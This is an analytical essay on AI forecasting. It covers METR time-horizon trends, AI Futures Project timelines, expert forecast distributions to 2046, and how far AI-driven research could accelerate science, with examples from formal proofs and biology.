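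To estimate a horizon, METR times skilled people on each task, has an AI attempt the same tasks and fits a curve to the results. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write METR's original curve as

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

where p is the AI's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t. The term α measures the AI's ability, and β measures how quickly its odds of success fall as tasks get longer. The time horizon is the value of t at which p is 50%. Suppose that the odds halve each time the task length doubles. An AI with a 27-hour horizon would then have an 80% chance of success only on tasks of just under seven hours.

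Going from 27 hours to a working year of 2,000 hours is a 74-fold increase, or about 6.2 doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, that would take 22 months, so by about September 2028 AI would complete half of the checkable tasks that take a skilled person a year.

The starting point is uncertain because few people have time to attempt very long tasks. When METR (2026) revised its tasks in January, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that took eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. In March, one model's horizon was about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data and found that a systematic error in the human times could shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But an error that large would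 move the 2028 date by only about four months.

The doubling time matters more, because at the old rate of seven months, the same extension would take until the middle of 2030. ErnestScribbler found that the measured doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but that doesn't show whether the trend will last. *METR Time Horizons* attributes the recent pace to rapid growth in spending on reinforcement learning, which trains models by trial and error. It predicts a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once this training takes up a sizeable share of computing budgets. The November study showed no slowdown, with a doubling every 3.6 months, or a tenfold increase each year. Using AI to speed up AI research could also shorten the doubling time.

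A given multiple may not always represent the same amount of progress, either. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks of between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Difficulty rose more steadily with length outside that range, but their data can't show whether this would continue up to 2,000 hours.

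The trend could also continue on tasks that are easy to check while AI remains poor at others. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues found that models were improving on tasks that are hard to score. But a year of research involves repeated choices about what to try next, and these are more like designing an evaluation than fixing a program, which can be checked by running it.

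Data from real work suggest much shorter time horizons. Udinmwen reports that OpenAI's agents complete 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours, but fail at 75% of complex coding tasks on the systems that run the company's models. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons from inside OpenAI and Google with estimates for the same models based on METR's trend. For the length of task that models complete 80% of the time, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Naam's figures imply that OpenAI's internal horizon is about 12 minutes.

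Critics replied that some real requests are impossible and that Anthropic may be far ahead of both companies. If the horizon on real work were always 33 times shorter than on METR's tasks, it would reach any given length five doublings, or 18 months, later. Naam's more serious finding is that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than METR's trend between June and October. Four months is short, but if the gap keeps widening, the 2028 date will be little help in predicting when AI can do a year of real research.

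### How the AI Futures Project got to 2027

The AI Futures Project based its November forecasts mainly on METR's Anthropic study. Lifland and colleagues first estimated how much of the acceleration came from AI. METR's figures imply that AI alone is making progress about 1.7 times as fast as in the past, which is roughly what we get by attributing 80% of the increase to AI. They then used several methods to estimate when a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive:

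| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Keep only those runs of the group's own model in which AI speeds up progress 1.7-fold in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the trend in how much extra speed-up each point on the capabilities index brings | July or December 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated | Late 2027 |
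| Extend staff estimates of their own speed-up | Mid-2028 |

Under the straight-line method, the milestone arrives in 2027 even if progress accelerates no further, so reaching it by then doesn't require a strong feedback loop. Feedback matters more for progress after that. Lifland and colleagues give a 35–65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI will arrive before 2028, within months of the earlier milestone.

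Most of these dates are close together, but this agreement is weaker support than it seems because nearly all the methods use data from Anthropic. If the company is unusual or METR's estimate is too high, the dates from those methods will all be wrong. The first method's date also depends on when the acceleration began, and it moved later when Lifland and colleagues also required a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026.

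The group had already brought its forecasts forward twice that year. Those updates focused on an easier milestone, the Automated Coder, which is reached when a company would rather lay off its software engineers than stop using AI to write code. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Time horizons were growing faster than they had assumed, and Claude Opus 4.6 impressed Kokotajlo enough that he cut his estimate of the horizon needed for the milestone from three years to one.

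By August, Kokotajlo's median was November 2027 and Lifland's was January 2030. Kokotajlo's 80% interval ended in April 2030, and Lifland's ended in October 2070.

The August update also introduced a new method, based on how much AI speeds up programmers. Lifland and colleagues assumed that the speed-up minus 1 doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo estimated a current speed-up of 2, a doubling time of five months, and a speed-up of 20 for an Automated Coder. The speed-up minus 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the Automated Coder in May 2028.

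These assumptions help explain why the pace of AI progress in November was so unlikely under the group's model. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive of the three, the model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress at least 1.7-fold by then. Kokotajlo's August estimates implied that programmers would be working about 2.5 times as fast in November, but by Cotra's reasoning, the acceleration METR found needs a labour speed-up closer to tenfold. Either AI was already helping researchers much more than Kokotajlo thought, or extra labour speeds up progress more than these models assume. Lifland and colleagues considered changing both their model's settings and its structure but reached no firm conclusion.

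Lifland and colleagues' model gave METR's result less than a 4% chance, so either the model or the measurement could be wrong. They mostly blamed the model, which is reasonable after a year in which progress kept beating their forecasts. But METR's range goes down to 1.3, which was much more likely under the model. Someone who trusted the old model at all should therefore put the true speed-up somewhat below 1.7 and the dates somewhat later than those in the table.

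### Can the speed-up be trusted?

Researchers are poor judges of how much AI helps them. In an April 2026 survey, Anthropic staff estimated on average that AI made them four times as fast at coding, whereas a METR study of developers published in February measured a speed-up of only 1.04 to 1.2 times. METR thought its figures were too low, because people who found AI most useful were less willing to take part. METR (2026) had also criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample and its framing. By October, staff put their speed-up at about twelvefold, which fits Cotra's estimate, but that figure comes from emoji reactions to informal Slack polls.

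Lifland and colleagues reply that exaggeration affects the estimated size of the speed-up more than its trend. If staff always overestimate by a similar amount, their answers can still show how quickly the speed-up is growing. METR's twofold estimate doesn't depend on these surveys, because its main public evidence is benchmark scores. Self-reports matter more to the claim that labour has become ten times as productive and to the mid-2028 date.

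The concern about redactions is harder to answer, because Anthropic could remove any non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, argued that these details could show other companies how to go faster. METR accepted no payment for the work and is funded by donations (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). It also controlled its own conclusions. But it depends on companies for future access, and it disclosed that one member of the team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic.

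Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that the hidden evidence makes a stronger case than the public evidence. But METR also wrote that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so seeing it might not settle the matter.

Anthropic's own statements are broadly consistent with METR's. In a public document in August, the company said that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that in the private version, the central estimate was just below two, and Anthropic considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considered it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

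AI can speed up research even if it has poor judgement, because people can supply the judgement while AI writes code and runs experiments. Quick, easy experiments can also partly replace judgement, since a team that can test twenty ideas has less need to guess which one will work. But work other than coding limits the speed-up, as METR researcher Thomas Kwa has argued in a personal analysis that some colleagues dispute. If such work takes half of researchers' time and AI can't speed it up, even instant coding can at most double their output. By the same reasoning, a tenfold speed-up is possible only if no more than a tenth of the original work still goes at its old pace. So either AI already helps with much of the thinking, or the true speed-up is less than tenfold.

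Computing power may eventually limit the loop. Davidson argues that the doubling of progress already rules out the strictest version of this claim, that extra labour makes little difference unless computing power grows faster too. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But bottlenecks could appear later, because some algorithms may show their benefits only in much larger training runs, which no amount of labour can replace.

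METR's result doesn't show whether the loop will keep accelerating, because a surge in research labour would have sped up progress for a while whether r was 0.8 or 1.2. Davidson now expects full automation much sooner than before, but is only moderately more confident that an intelligence explosion would follow, and thinks it "still could go either way". Even without an intelligence explosion, Davidson expects full automation to make AI progress two to three times as fast.

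## When do forecasters expect the transition, and how far apart are they?

Forecasters' central dates for very capable AI now run from about 2027 to 2050. The gap used to be wider. Ord, writing for Forethought, cites the AI policy researcher Helen Toner's observation that before ChatGPT, people with "short timelines" expected AGI in ten to twenty years. People with "long timelines" saw no sign that it would come within thirty years, if it came this century at all. Many people known for long timelines now say ten or twenty years, as those with short timelines did then.

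The table lists the main forecasts roughly by date. A ≈ marks a probability worked out from the forecaster's other figures, using the method explained below.

| Forecaster | When stated | Milestone | Median | 80% interval | By end of 2030 | By end of 2036 | By end of 2046 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | 35–65% chance before 2028 | – | – | – | – |
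| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | January 2026 | AI at the level of Nobel laureates in several fields | 2027–2028 (a range) | – | – | – | – |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Early 2026 | AI as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 2030 | 2027 to after 2050 | 50% | 76% | ≈87% |
| Dwarkesh Patel, podcast host | By early 2026 | AI that learns any white-collar job as easily as a person | 2032 | – | – | Over 50% | Over 50% |
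| Metaculus | Early 2026 | AGI by the site's criteria | About 2033 | – | – | Over 50% | Over 50% |
| Toby Ord | Early 2026 | Transformative AI | 2038 | 2029 to 2126 | ≈20% | ≈46% | ≈63% |
| Ege Erdil | By early 2026 | Full automation of remote work | 2045 | – | – | – | Just over 50% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | Spring 2026 | AGI | 2047, if before 2100 | – | – | – | ≈39% |
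| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | Spring 2026 | AGI | 2050, if before 2100 | – | ≈3% | ≈15% | ≈35% |

These rows are hard to compare because their milestones differ. The institute's definition of AGI requires a system on sale that beats strong professionals in every desk job, while Metaculus uses an easier test. Sarma and colleagues explain that a forecasting site has to choose criteria that somebody can check. Those narrower criteria are easier to meet, so they expect the site's dates to be earlier than those from surveys. Ord's curve is for AI that could take over the world if its aims were wrong and that is also doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress, and requiring both can only make the date later.

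Company leaders give some of the earliest dates. In January 2025, Amodei said that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027, and a month later that something similar would almost certainly exist by 2030. In January 2026, he said AI at the level of Nobel laureates was one to two years away, so his wording had changed but the expected wait was about as long as a year earlier. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) noted that the leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years. Todd found that when these leaders said six months, six to 18 months was about right. Stretching Amodei's one to two years in the same way gives one to six years, or 2027 to early 2032. This range is rough because Todd's rule comes from much shorter forecasts.

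Individual experts also disagree widely, which the medians in the table don't show. In the first report from the institute's panel, summarised by Wladawsky-Berger (2025), the top quarter of experts gave AI an 81% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem, or helping substantially in solving one, by 2040. The bottom quarter gave it 30%. The top quarter also expected AI-discovered drugs to make up 50% of sales of newly approved US drugs in 2040, while the bottom quarter expected 10%. By comparison, the experts' and superforecasters' medians for AGI are only three years apart.

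The same report gave a 23% chance to a scenario of rapid AI progress by 2030 and 28% to a slow one. The institute later corrected the wording of the question behind these figures. As a commenter on *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* pointed out, they are the chances that each scenario will match reality best, not that everything in it will come true.

### The case for a broad distribution

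Ord's 80% interval is almost a century wide, and Ord argues that everyone's should have roughly this shape. One reason is that the people who disagree are intelligent and well informed, and draw on different evidence from different fields. A narrow range of dates would require you to think it very unlikely that an equally capable person who disagrees with you sees the matter more clearly, even though between equals that happens half the time.

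Ord's other reason is that the experts are unsure. Kokotajlo is known for early dates, but the early-2026 curve gave a 28% chance of the milestone during the current US presidential term, 35% in the next term, 13% in the one after that and 24% later still. Epoch AI collected the leading estimates in 2023, and each had an 80% interval at least fifty years wide.

Ord suspects that much of the argument about timelines comes from people describing different parts of the same probability distribution. People who worry about a catastrophe talk about the next few years, because a transformation that soon would matter a great deal even if it is unlikely. More conservative people reply that ten to twenty years is more likely than a few. Ord's distribution is consistent with both. Quoting a single year makes the argument worse. When *AI 2027* came out, its authors considered 2027 the most likely year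 and their medians were somewhat later, but many news outlets reported the scenario as a precise prediction. Ord expects some people to dismiss the whole field if 2027 passes without a transformation.

The argument from disagreement is weaker if some forecasters are better than others. In Todd's comparison, superforecasters underestimated recent progress more than AI experts did. This is only a modest reason to give the superforecasters' later dates less weight, because people who expected human-level AI early were no better than others at predicting 2025 test scores.

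Some of the disagreement is also about definitions. Combining Erdil's date for remote work with Metaculus's date for a system that passes a Turing test and controls robots would produce a wide curve that didn't describe any particular event. Anyone who widens a forecast because experts disagree should first set aside any disagreement that comes from different milestones.

Some of the later dates may also reflect habit. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of past predictions in which forecasters tended to put AGI 15 to 25 years away, no matter when they made the prediction. Erdil's median and the expert panel's are both about that far off. The analysis used a small set of predictions, so it isn't a strong reason to dismiss either median.

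### The chance of a transition by 2046

Ord gives no probability for 2046, but we can estimate one from the essay's figures. Ord gives a 10% chance within 3 years of early 2026, 50% within 12 years and 90% within 100 years. These points are easiest to join on a logarithmic scale, where each doubling of the wait covers the same distance. The end of 2046 is about 20.75 years after the starting date.

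1. The distance from the median to the 90% point is ln(100 ÷ 12) = 2.12. The distance from the median to the end of 2046 is ln(20.75 ÷ 12) = 0.55, which is 26% of the way.
2. If probability rose evenly along this stretch, the chance by the end of 2046 would be 50% + 0.26 × 40%, or about 60%.
3. Ord's curve has a hump, so more of the probability should lie close to the median. On a bell curve, the 90% point is 1.28 standard deviations above the median. The end of 2046 is then 0.26 × 1.28 = 0.33 standard deviations above it, which gives about 63%.

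The same method gives about 20% by the end of 2030. Ord separately puts the chance within five years at about one in five, so the reconstructed curve is probably close to the real one, at least in its early part.

The choice between a straight line and a bell curve changes the answer by only three percentage points. It matters much more whose forecast we use. Suppose we take Kokotajlo's early-2026 curve as the early view, Ord's as the broad view and the expert panel's as the late view, and average them. The weights here are purely illustrative:

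| Weights | By end of 2030 | By end of 2036 | By end of 2046 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third each | 24% | 46% | 62% |
| Half early, a quarter each for the others | 31% | 53% | 68% |
| Half late, a quarter each for the others | 19% | 38% | 55% |

All three mixtures put the chance below one third by 2030 and above one half by 2046. If the other two views are weighted equally, the late view would need more than about 60% of the total weight to bring the 2046 figure below 50%. The averages are best read as a rough chance that AI will be capable enough to cause a transition, because they combine three different milestones, two of which don't measure whether science or the economy has changed.

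### How far should the evidence of autumn 2026 narrow the range?

All three curves date from the first half of 2026. Since then, METR has estimated that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before, and Lifland and colleagues have concluded that a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027. AI also seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem, decades before most researchers expected, though the solution still needs formal validation. In most of the errors Todd found, progress was faster than forecasters expected. Someone who agreed with Ord's curve in the spring should therefore have moved some probability from late dates to early ones.

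How much to change a forecast depends on how surprising this evidence would be if the transition were still far off. Ord's curve gives about 20% to the years up to 2030, 43% to 2031–2046 and 37% to later dates. Suppose the autumn's evidence was three times as likely if the transition comes by 2030 as if it comes after 2046, and twice as likely if it comes in between. Multiplying the three probabilities by 3, 2 and 1 gives 60, 86 and 37. Dividing each by their total of 183 gives new probabilities of 33%, 47% and 20%, so the chance of a transition by 2046 rises from 63% to 80%. If the evidence was only 1.5 and 1.25 times as likely, the chance rises to 69%.

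These factors are guesses. By the same calculation, to be 95% sure of a transition by 2046, someone who started with Ord's curve would need evidence about eleven times as likely if the transition comes by then as if it comes later. The autumn's evidence seems unlikely to be that strong. Much of it comes from one company, and it mostly concerns AI research and mathematics, whereas Ord's milestone requires science and technology as a whole to progress twice as fast.

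The AI Futures Project's record is also a reason for caution. In August 2026, the group wrote that its timelines had shortened only slightly and that better modelling and evidence had made it somewhat more confident. Less than three months later, METR's findings surprised it so much that it moved its dates sharply earlier. Slower progress than it now expects could surprise it too.

Politics could cause such a delay, and Nardo warns that politics is much harder to forecast than technology. A war or a strict law could postpone a transition by many years even if AI research is now moving very fast. We therefore learn more from the new evidence about how soon a transition could happen than about how late. Raising Ord's 63% to 70–80% seems reasonable, but that still leaves a 20–30% chance that the transition comes after 2046.

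### Disagreement about capability and about effects

Forecasters disagree about how soon AI will be capable enough to transform the world and about how quickly the world will then change. Sarma and colleagues describe three groups of experts that differ on both questions.

- **Scaling maximalists** expect today's methods to produce AGI by the late 2020s or early 2030s, given much more computing power and some help from AI in research. Amodei is an example.
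- **Paradigm shift advocates** think deep learning is a sound foundation but needs new ideas. Some expect these to come from targeted improvements, with AGI in the 2030s or 2040s. Others think a more radical change is needed and expect AGI in the 2050s or later.
- **Economic sceptics** may accept an early date for AGI, but they expect the economy to change slowly, with a transformation in the 2040s or later.

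The first two groups disagree about capability. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner in the second group, argues that language models can't reach human-level intelligence because they have no model of the world and cannot plan. But even he said in 2024 that human-level AI would take "several years if not a decade", while warning that it could take much longer. A stronger version of this view holds that present systems can't invent the methods that would replace them, because that takes a kind of creative leap they can't reliably make. If so, AI could greatly speed up routine research, but progress would still require a human breakthrough.

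Sarma and colleagues thought the best test would be whether much larger models could solve new problems or would only keep improving on familiar ones. The mathematical results of 2026 count heavily against the strong claim that models only get better at familiar problems, since nobody had solved these problems before and the models could not have copied the answers. The results don't settle whether models can do original research in fields where good work is hard to recognise. METR, for example, found none of the AI-designed evaluations it tested useful.

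This has little bearing on the economic sceptics' view, because a hospital or factory may take just as long to reorganise however good AI is at mathematics. People outside the field seem to make a similar distinction. According to EconoTimes' *Clark Says AI Could Lift U.S. GDP to $44 Trillion by 2030* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute found that about 80% of each group it surveyed thought life at the end of 2030 would be broadly similar to life in 2026. That figure is the share of people who expected little change, not the probability they gave it. It is also compatible with fairly early dates for capability, since a system that first appears in 2029 would have little time to change anything by the end of 2030.

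In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) compared Anthropic's staff with the American public to find out whether disagreement about AI's capabilities matters more than disagreement about its effects. The two groups seem to disagree mainly about what AI will be able to do, and much less about what would follow for jobs. 91% of staff and 39% of US adults expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. More than half of the staff, but only 5% of US workers, think AI could do at least four-fifths of their present job by then. In both groups, however, people who expect AI to do more of their own job also expect higher unemployment, and the link is about equally strong.

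METR's 2025 survey of AI forecasting experts and superforecasters found nearly the opposite. The two groups disagreed much more about upheaval in society than about the speed of AI progress. The surveys' results may differ because the people surveyed were different. Anthropic's staff use the newest models every day and most Americans do not, so their disagreement about capability isn't surprising. Both of METR's groups had closely studied forecasts of AI or other events, which leaves more room for disagreement about how societies respond. The questions also differed, since higher unemployment is a much milder outcome than world energy use doubling within a year.

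Even the word "slow" can refer to either kind of forecast. "Takeoff" is the period after AI reaches human level. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a takeoff slow if superintelligence takes decades or centuries to follow. The AI researcher Paul Christiano calls a takeoff slow if the economy doubles over four years before it first doubles in one year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, so an economic sceptic would consider even Christiano's slow takeoff extraordinarily fast.

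The delay between capability and effects can matter as much as the date of the capability. If large effects on society follow ten years after AI matches top experts, they will appear by the end of 2046 only if AI reaches that level by the end of 2036, which has a 76% chance on Kokotajlo's early-2026 curve. If the delay is sixteen years, AI has to reach that level by the end of 2030, and the chance falls to 50%. An economic sceptic could therefore accept Kokotajlo's dates for capability and still give visible effects by 2046 no more than an even chance. On the expert panel's curve for AGI, the same two delays give chances of about 15% and 3%.

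## How much faster can science go?

Even if AI matches the best human researchers by 2030, medicine and industry will change only as fast as AI makes discoveries. The boldest well-known forecast is a century of progress in a decade. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) illustrate this by compressing the discoveries and inventions of 1925–2025 into the ten years after 1925. People would have walked on the Moon by mid-1929, and the first atomic bomb test would have come only about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission. They think a speed-up of this size is more likely than not in the decade after AI can do almost all the intellectual work of research, unless people agree to slow AI down.

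In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei makes the narrower forecast that biology and medicine will advance by 50 to 100 years within 5 to 10 years of the arrival of "powerful AI". Amodei defines this as AI that is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields and runs as millions of copies, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. Amodei expects the resulting "compressed 21st century" to end most cancer and nearly all infectious disease, but calls the estimated speedup a guess. Amodei also doubts that a hundred years of progress could fit into one year, because experiments take time and researchers often need one result before they can design the next experiment.

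### From research effort to progress

MacAskill and Moorhouse base their forecast on an "idea production function", which economists use to relate technological progress to the amount of research and the amount already known:

growth rate of technology = α × S^λ × A^(−β)

Here S is research effort (measured in effective researchers), A is the level of technology, and α is a constant. The exponent λ allows for duplicated work. With λ = 0.75, a hundred times as many researchers make progress only about 30 times as fast. The exponent β measures how much harder new ideas are to find once people have found the easy ones, and MacAskill and Moorhouse set it at 2.4.

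That value comes from the economist Nicholas Bloom and co-authors, who found that research productivity has fallen steeply. The effective number of researchers in the world grew about 20-fold between 1930 and 2020, while technology kept improving at roughly the same rate. The average researcher in 2020 therefore added about a twentieth as much to the growth rate as one in 1930. If λ is 0.75, duplication explains about a factor of two of this decline, and the growing difficulty of finding ideas explains about a factor of ten.

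In this model, research effort that grows by 4% a year raises total factor productivity by 0.75 × 4% ÷ 2.4, or 1.25% a year. A century at that rate multiplies productivity by about 3.5. To fit the same rise into a decade:

1. Research effort first has to jump 21.5-fold, because 21.5^0.75 is 10.
2. It then has to grow by 40% a year instead of 4%, because ideas now get harder to find ten times as fast. Over ten years, that is another 29-fold increase.
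3. Multiplying the two gives an increase of about 620-fold.

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect far more than that. Even in their conservative scenario, where training runs stop growing and AI doesn't speed up its own development, the research effort supplied by AI grows fivefold each year, or about ten-million-fold in a decade. The formula then gives more than 300 years of progress in ten years.

However, the formula counts only thinking as an input to research. In a second version, MacAskill and Moorhouse give thinking a weight of 70% and laboratories, equipment and physical labour a weight of 30%, which roughly matches how research budgets divide between labour and everything else. If the physical inputs don't grow, achieving a century of progress in a decade requires about 7,400 times as much thinking, which they round up to 10,000, still only a thousandth of ten million.

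This version is weak because it still assumes that extra thinking can make up for missing equipment without limit. A footnote to the paper gives results for a harsher assumption, that every doubling of research effort adds the same fixed amount to the pace of progress. A ten-million-fold increase then makes progress about 13 times as fast by the end of the decade. If effort grows steadily, the average over the decade is only about seven times, or 70 years of progress in ten, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. On this assumption, according to the footnote, the case "no longer seems clear". So the forecast depends less on how large the AI workforce becomes than on how well thinking can replace experiments, and nobody has measured that for AI of this kind.

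A smaller acceleration is much easier to reach. One of Ord's examples of a transformation is a doubling of the rate of technological progress. Under the 70/30 formula, that takes an 11-fold increase in thinking over a decade, again with no extra laboratories.

### The slowest step

For a single project, a simpler formula shows how much slow steps matter:

speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the project's time that AI can speed up, and s is how many times as fast that part becomes. Consider a drug that takes twelve years to develop, four for discovery and eight for trials. If AI makes discovery ten times as fast and the trials don't change, p is one third and s is 10. Development then takes 0.4 + 8 = 8.4 years, which is about 1.4 times as fast. Even if discovery were instant, the trials would still take eight years, so development would be only 1.5 times as fast.

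Once discovery takes 0.4 years, trials would have to shrink from eight years to 5.6 to make the whole programme twice as fast, and to 0.8 years to make it ten times as fast.

Amodei thinks something close to this is possible, because much of the delay comes from testing drugs that barely work. The average cancer drug adds a few months of life and has serious side effects, so researchers need a huge trial to tell whether it is worth taking. As a rule of thumb, a drug with twice the effect needs a quarter as many patients to prove it. Regulators approved the first mRNA vaccines for COVID-19 in nine months. Amodei expects delays of about a year for a drug that works very well. In the example, that would cut the programme to 1.4 years and make it 8.6 times as fast.

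The vaccines are a favourable case, though. Many people caught COVID-19 during the trials, so researchers could soon compare the vaccinated with the unvaccinated. A trial of a treatment that prevents Alzheimer's disease might take years even if the treatment works perfectly, because the participants would have stayed healthy for years without it. Amodei acknowledges the same difficulty for drugs against ageing and hopes for biological markers that would show the effect early.

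The formula also measures only how long one programme takes, and AI could increase the number of programmes. If AI finds ten times as many good drugs, and there are enough hospitals and volunteers to test them all, ten times as many will reach patients each year once the first eight years of trials are over. MacAskill and Moorhouse similarly argue that fixed delays would postpone the fast decade but wouldn't cancel it. This holds when projects are independent, as Amodei thinks most major biological discoveries are. When each drug builds on the trial results of the previous one, the delay recurs every time. Three such programmes in a row would take 25 years instead of 36.

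MacAskill and Moorhouse also argue that overall progress is an average across fields, so mathematics and computer science could make up for slow progress in medicine. If a third of all fields go ten times as fast and the others don't change, the average speed is four times what it was. But if a third of the work in every field goes ten times as fast and the rest doesn't change, each field goes only 1.4 times as fast. Averages can also hide what people care about, since even a century's worth of new theorems wouldn't make up for the lack of a cancer treatment. MacAskill and Moorhouse recognise a version of this problem when they note that a sector that becomes much more productive can shrink as a share of the economy.

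### Where a computer can check the result

AI can speed up science most in fields where results are quick to check. The times given below for biology and medicine are Amodei's.

| Field | How researchers check a result | How long one check takes |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and theoretical computer science | A computer checks a formal proof, or experts read a written one | About a day for the largest formal proof so far, or months of reading |
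| Cell biology | They grow cells and measure them | Days or weeks |
| Animal research | They treat animals and follow them | Months or more |
| Medicine | They treat patients and compare groups | Years, or decades for long-term outcomes |
| Particle physics | They collect data from an accelerator | Until the accelerator has produced enough data, or until somebody builds a larger one |

In a formal proof, a computer checks every step against the basic rules of logic, as Hales explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026). Lean is the most widely used language for such proofs. In autumn 2026, AI used it to settle some of the best-known open problems in mathematics.

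The most famous is the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 that determines how far the count of prime numbers can stray from its expected value. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof found by working with Claude. According to Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, it came with no paper, only Lean code. The code runs to 17 million lines, but volunteers needed only about a day to check it. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes four checks:

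1. Experts had already examined the formal statement of the hypothesis, which was part of Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics.
2. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors and obtained the same proof file.
3. Two independent tools confirmed that the code proves exactly Mathlib's statement, so nobody had quietly swapped in an easier one.
4. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof. Two of them come with their own formal proof that they cannot accept a false one.

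In October, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which much of theoretical computer science had relied on. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a logical formula, and the hypothesis holds that the time needed to solve it grows exponentially with the number of variables. The refutation is an algorithm that takes less than exponential time on very large formulas. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on two computer scientists' blog, Computational Complexity, reports that OpenAI supplied a Lean proof. Within two days, Anthropic had released its own refutation and two researchers had posted simpler proofs. OpenAI also arranged for Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi, who proposed the hypothesis in 1999, to study the result.

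On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that addressed 372 major open problems. In Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026), Lance Fortnow wrote that if the results held up, theoretical computer science had advanced more in a day than in the previous three decades. He also noted that the AI had solved fewer than 10% of the problems it attempted. But a low success rate matters little when a computer can sort the successes from the failures.

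Even in mathematics, though, people have to check what a formal proof proves. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard reports that only about 45% of OpenAI's papers came with Lean code. OpenAI has since retracted three of the papers without it because of a sign error. Buzzard also found that for about 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main result (quoted in theHigherGeometer, 2026). One paper, for example, claims to settle a 1960 conjecture in algebra, but its code proves only a corollary.

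A written proof can also differ from its formal version, so it can be wrong even when the formal theorem is right. OpenAI's September solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow, came fully formalised in Lean, according to Computational Complexity (2026). But *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) describes work by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showing that the Lean proof doesn't correspond to the written one.

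A correct answer may also have no practical use for a long time. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm just tries every possibility unless a formula has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses. No computer could store a formula that large. The refutation quickly changed what theorists believe about 3-SAT, but it doesn't help anyone solve a real scheduling problem. Averaging progress across fields may therefore mislead, because the fields that progress fastest may contribute little to technology at first.

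### Where researchers have to run an experiment

In biology, AI has become good at suggesting what to test. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) describes two cases involving Co-Scientist, the company's AI agent for generating and ranking hypotheses. In the first, the microbiologist José Penadés asked Co-Scientist how a family of drug-resistant bacteria spreads resistance. His team at Imperial College London had spent most of a decade working out the answer and hadn't published it. Within two days, Co-Scientist produced five explanations and ranked the team's first.

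DeepMind says the idea would have saved the team years, which may well be true. But the team could recognise the right explanation at once only because it had already done the experiments. A laboratory given the same five suggestions at the start would still have had to test them.

In the second case, the outcome was unknown beforehand. Gary Peltz of Stanford University was looking for existing drugs that might treat liver fibrosis, scarring that leads to cirrhosis. Peltz chose two candidates and Co-Scientist chose three. In tests on live human liver cells, neither of Peltz's drugs helped, while two of the AI's drugs blocked fibrosis and promoted cell regeneration. This is encouraging, but five drugs is a very small sample. If exactly two of the five worked, three drugs picked at random would include both of them 30% of the time. Many drugs that work in cells also go on to fail in patients.

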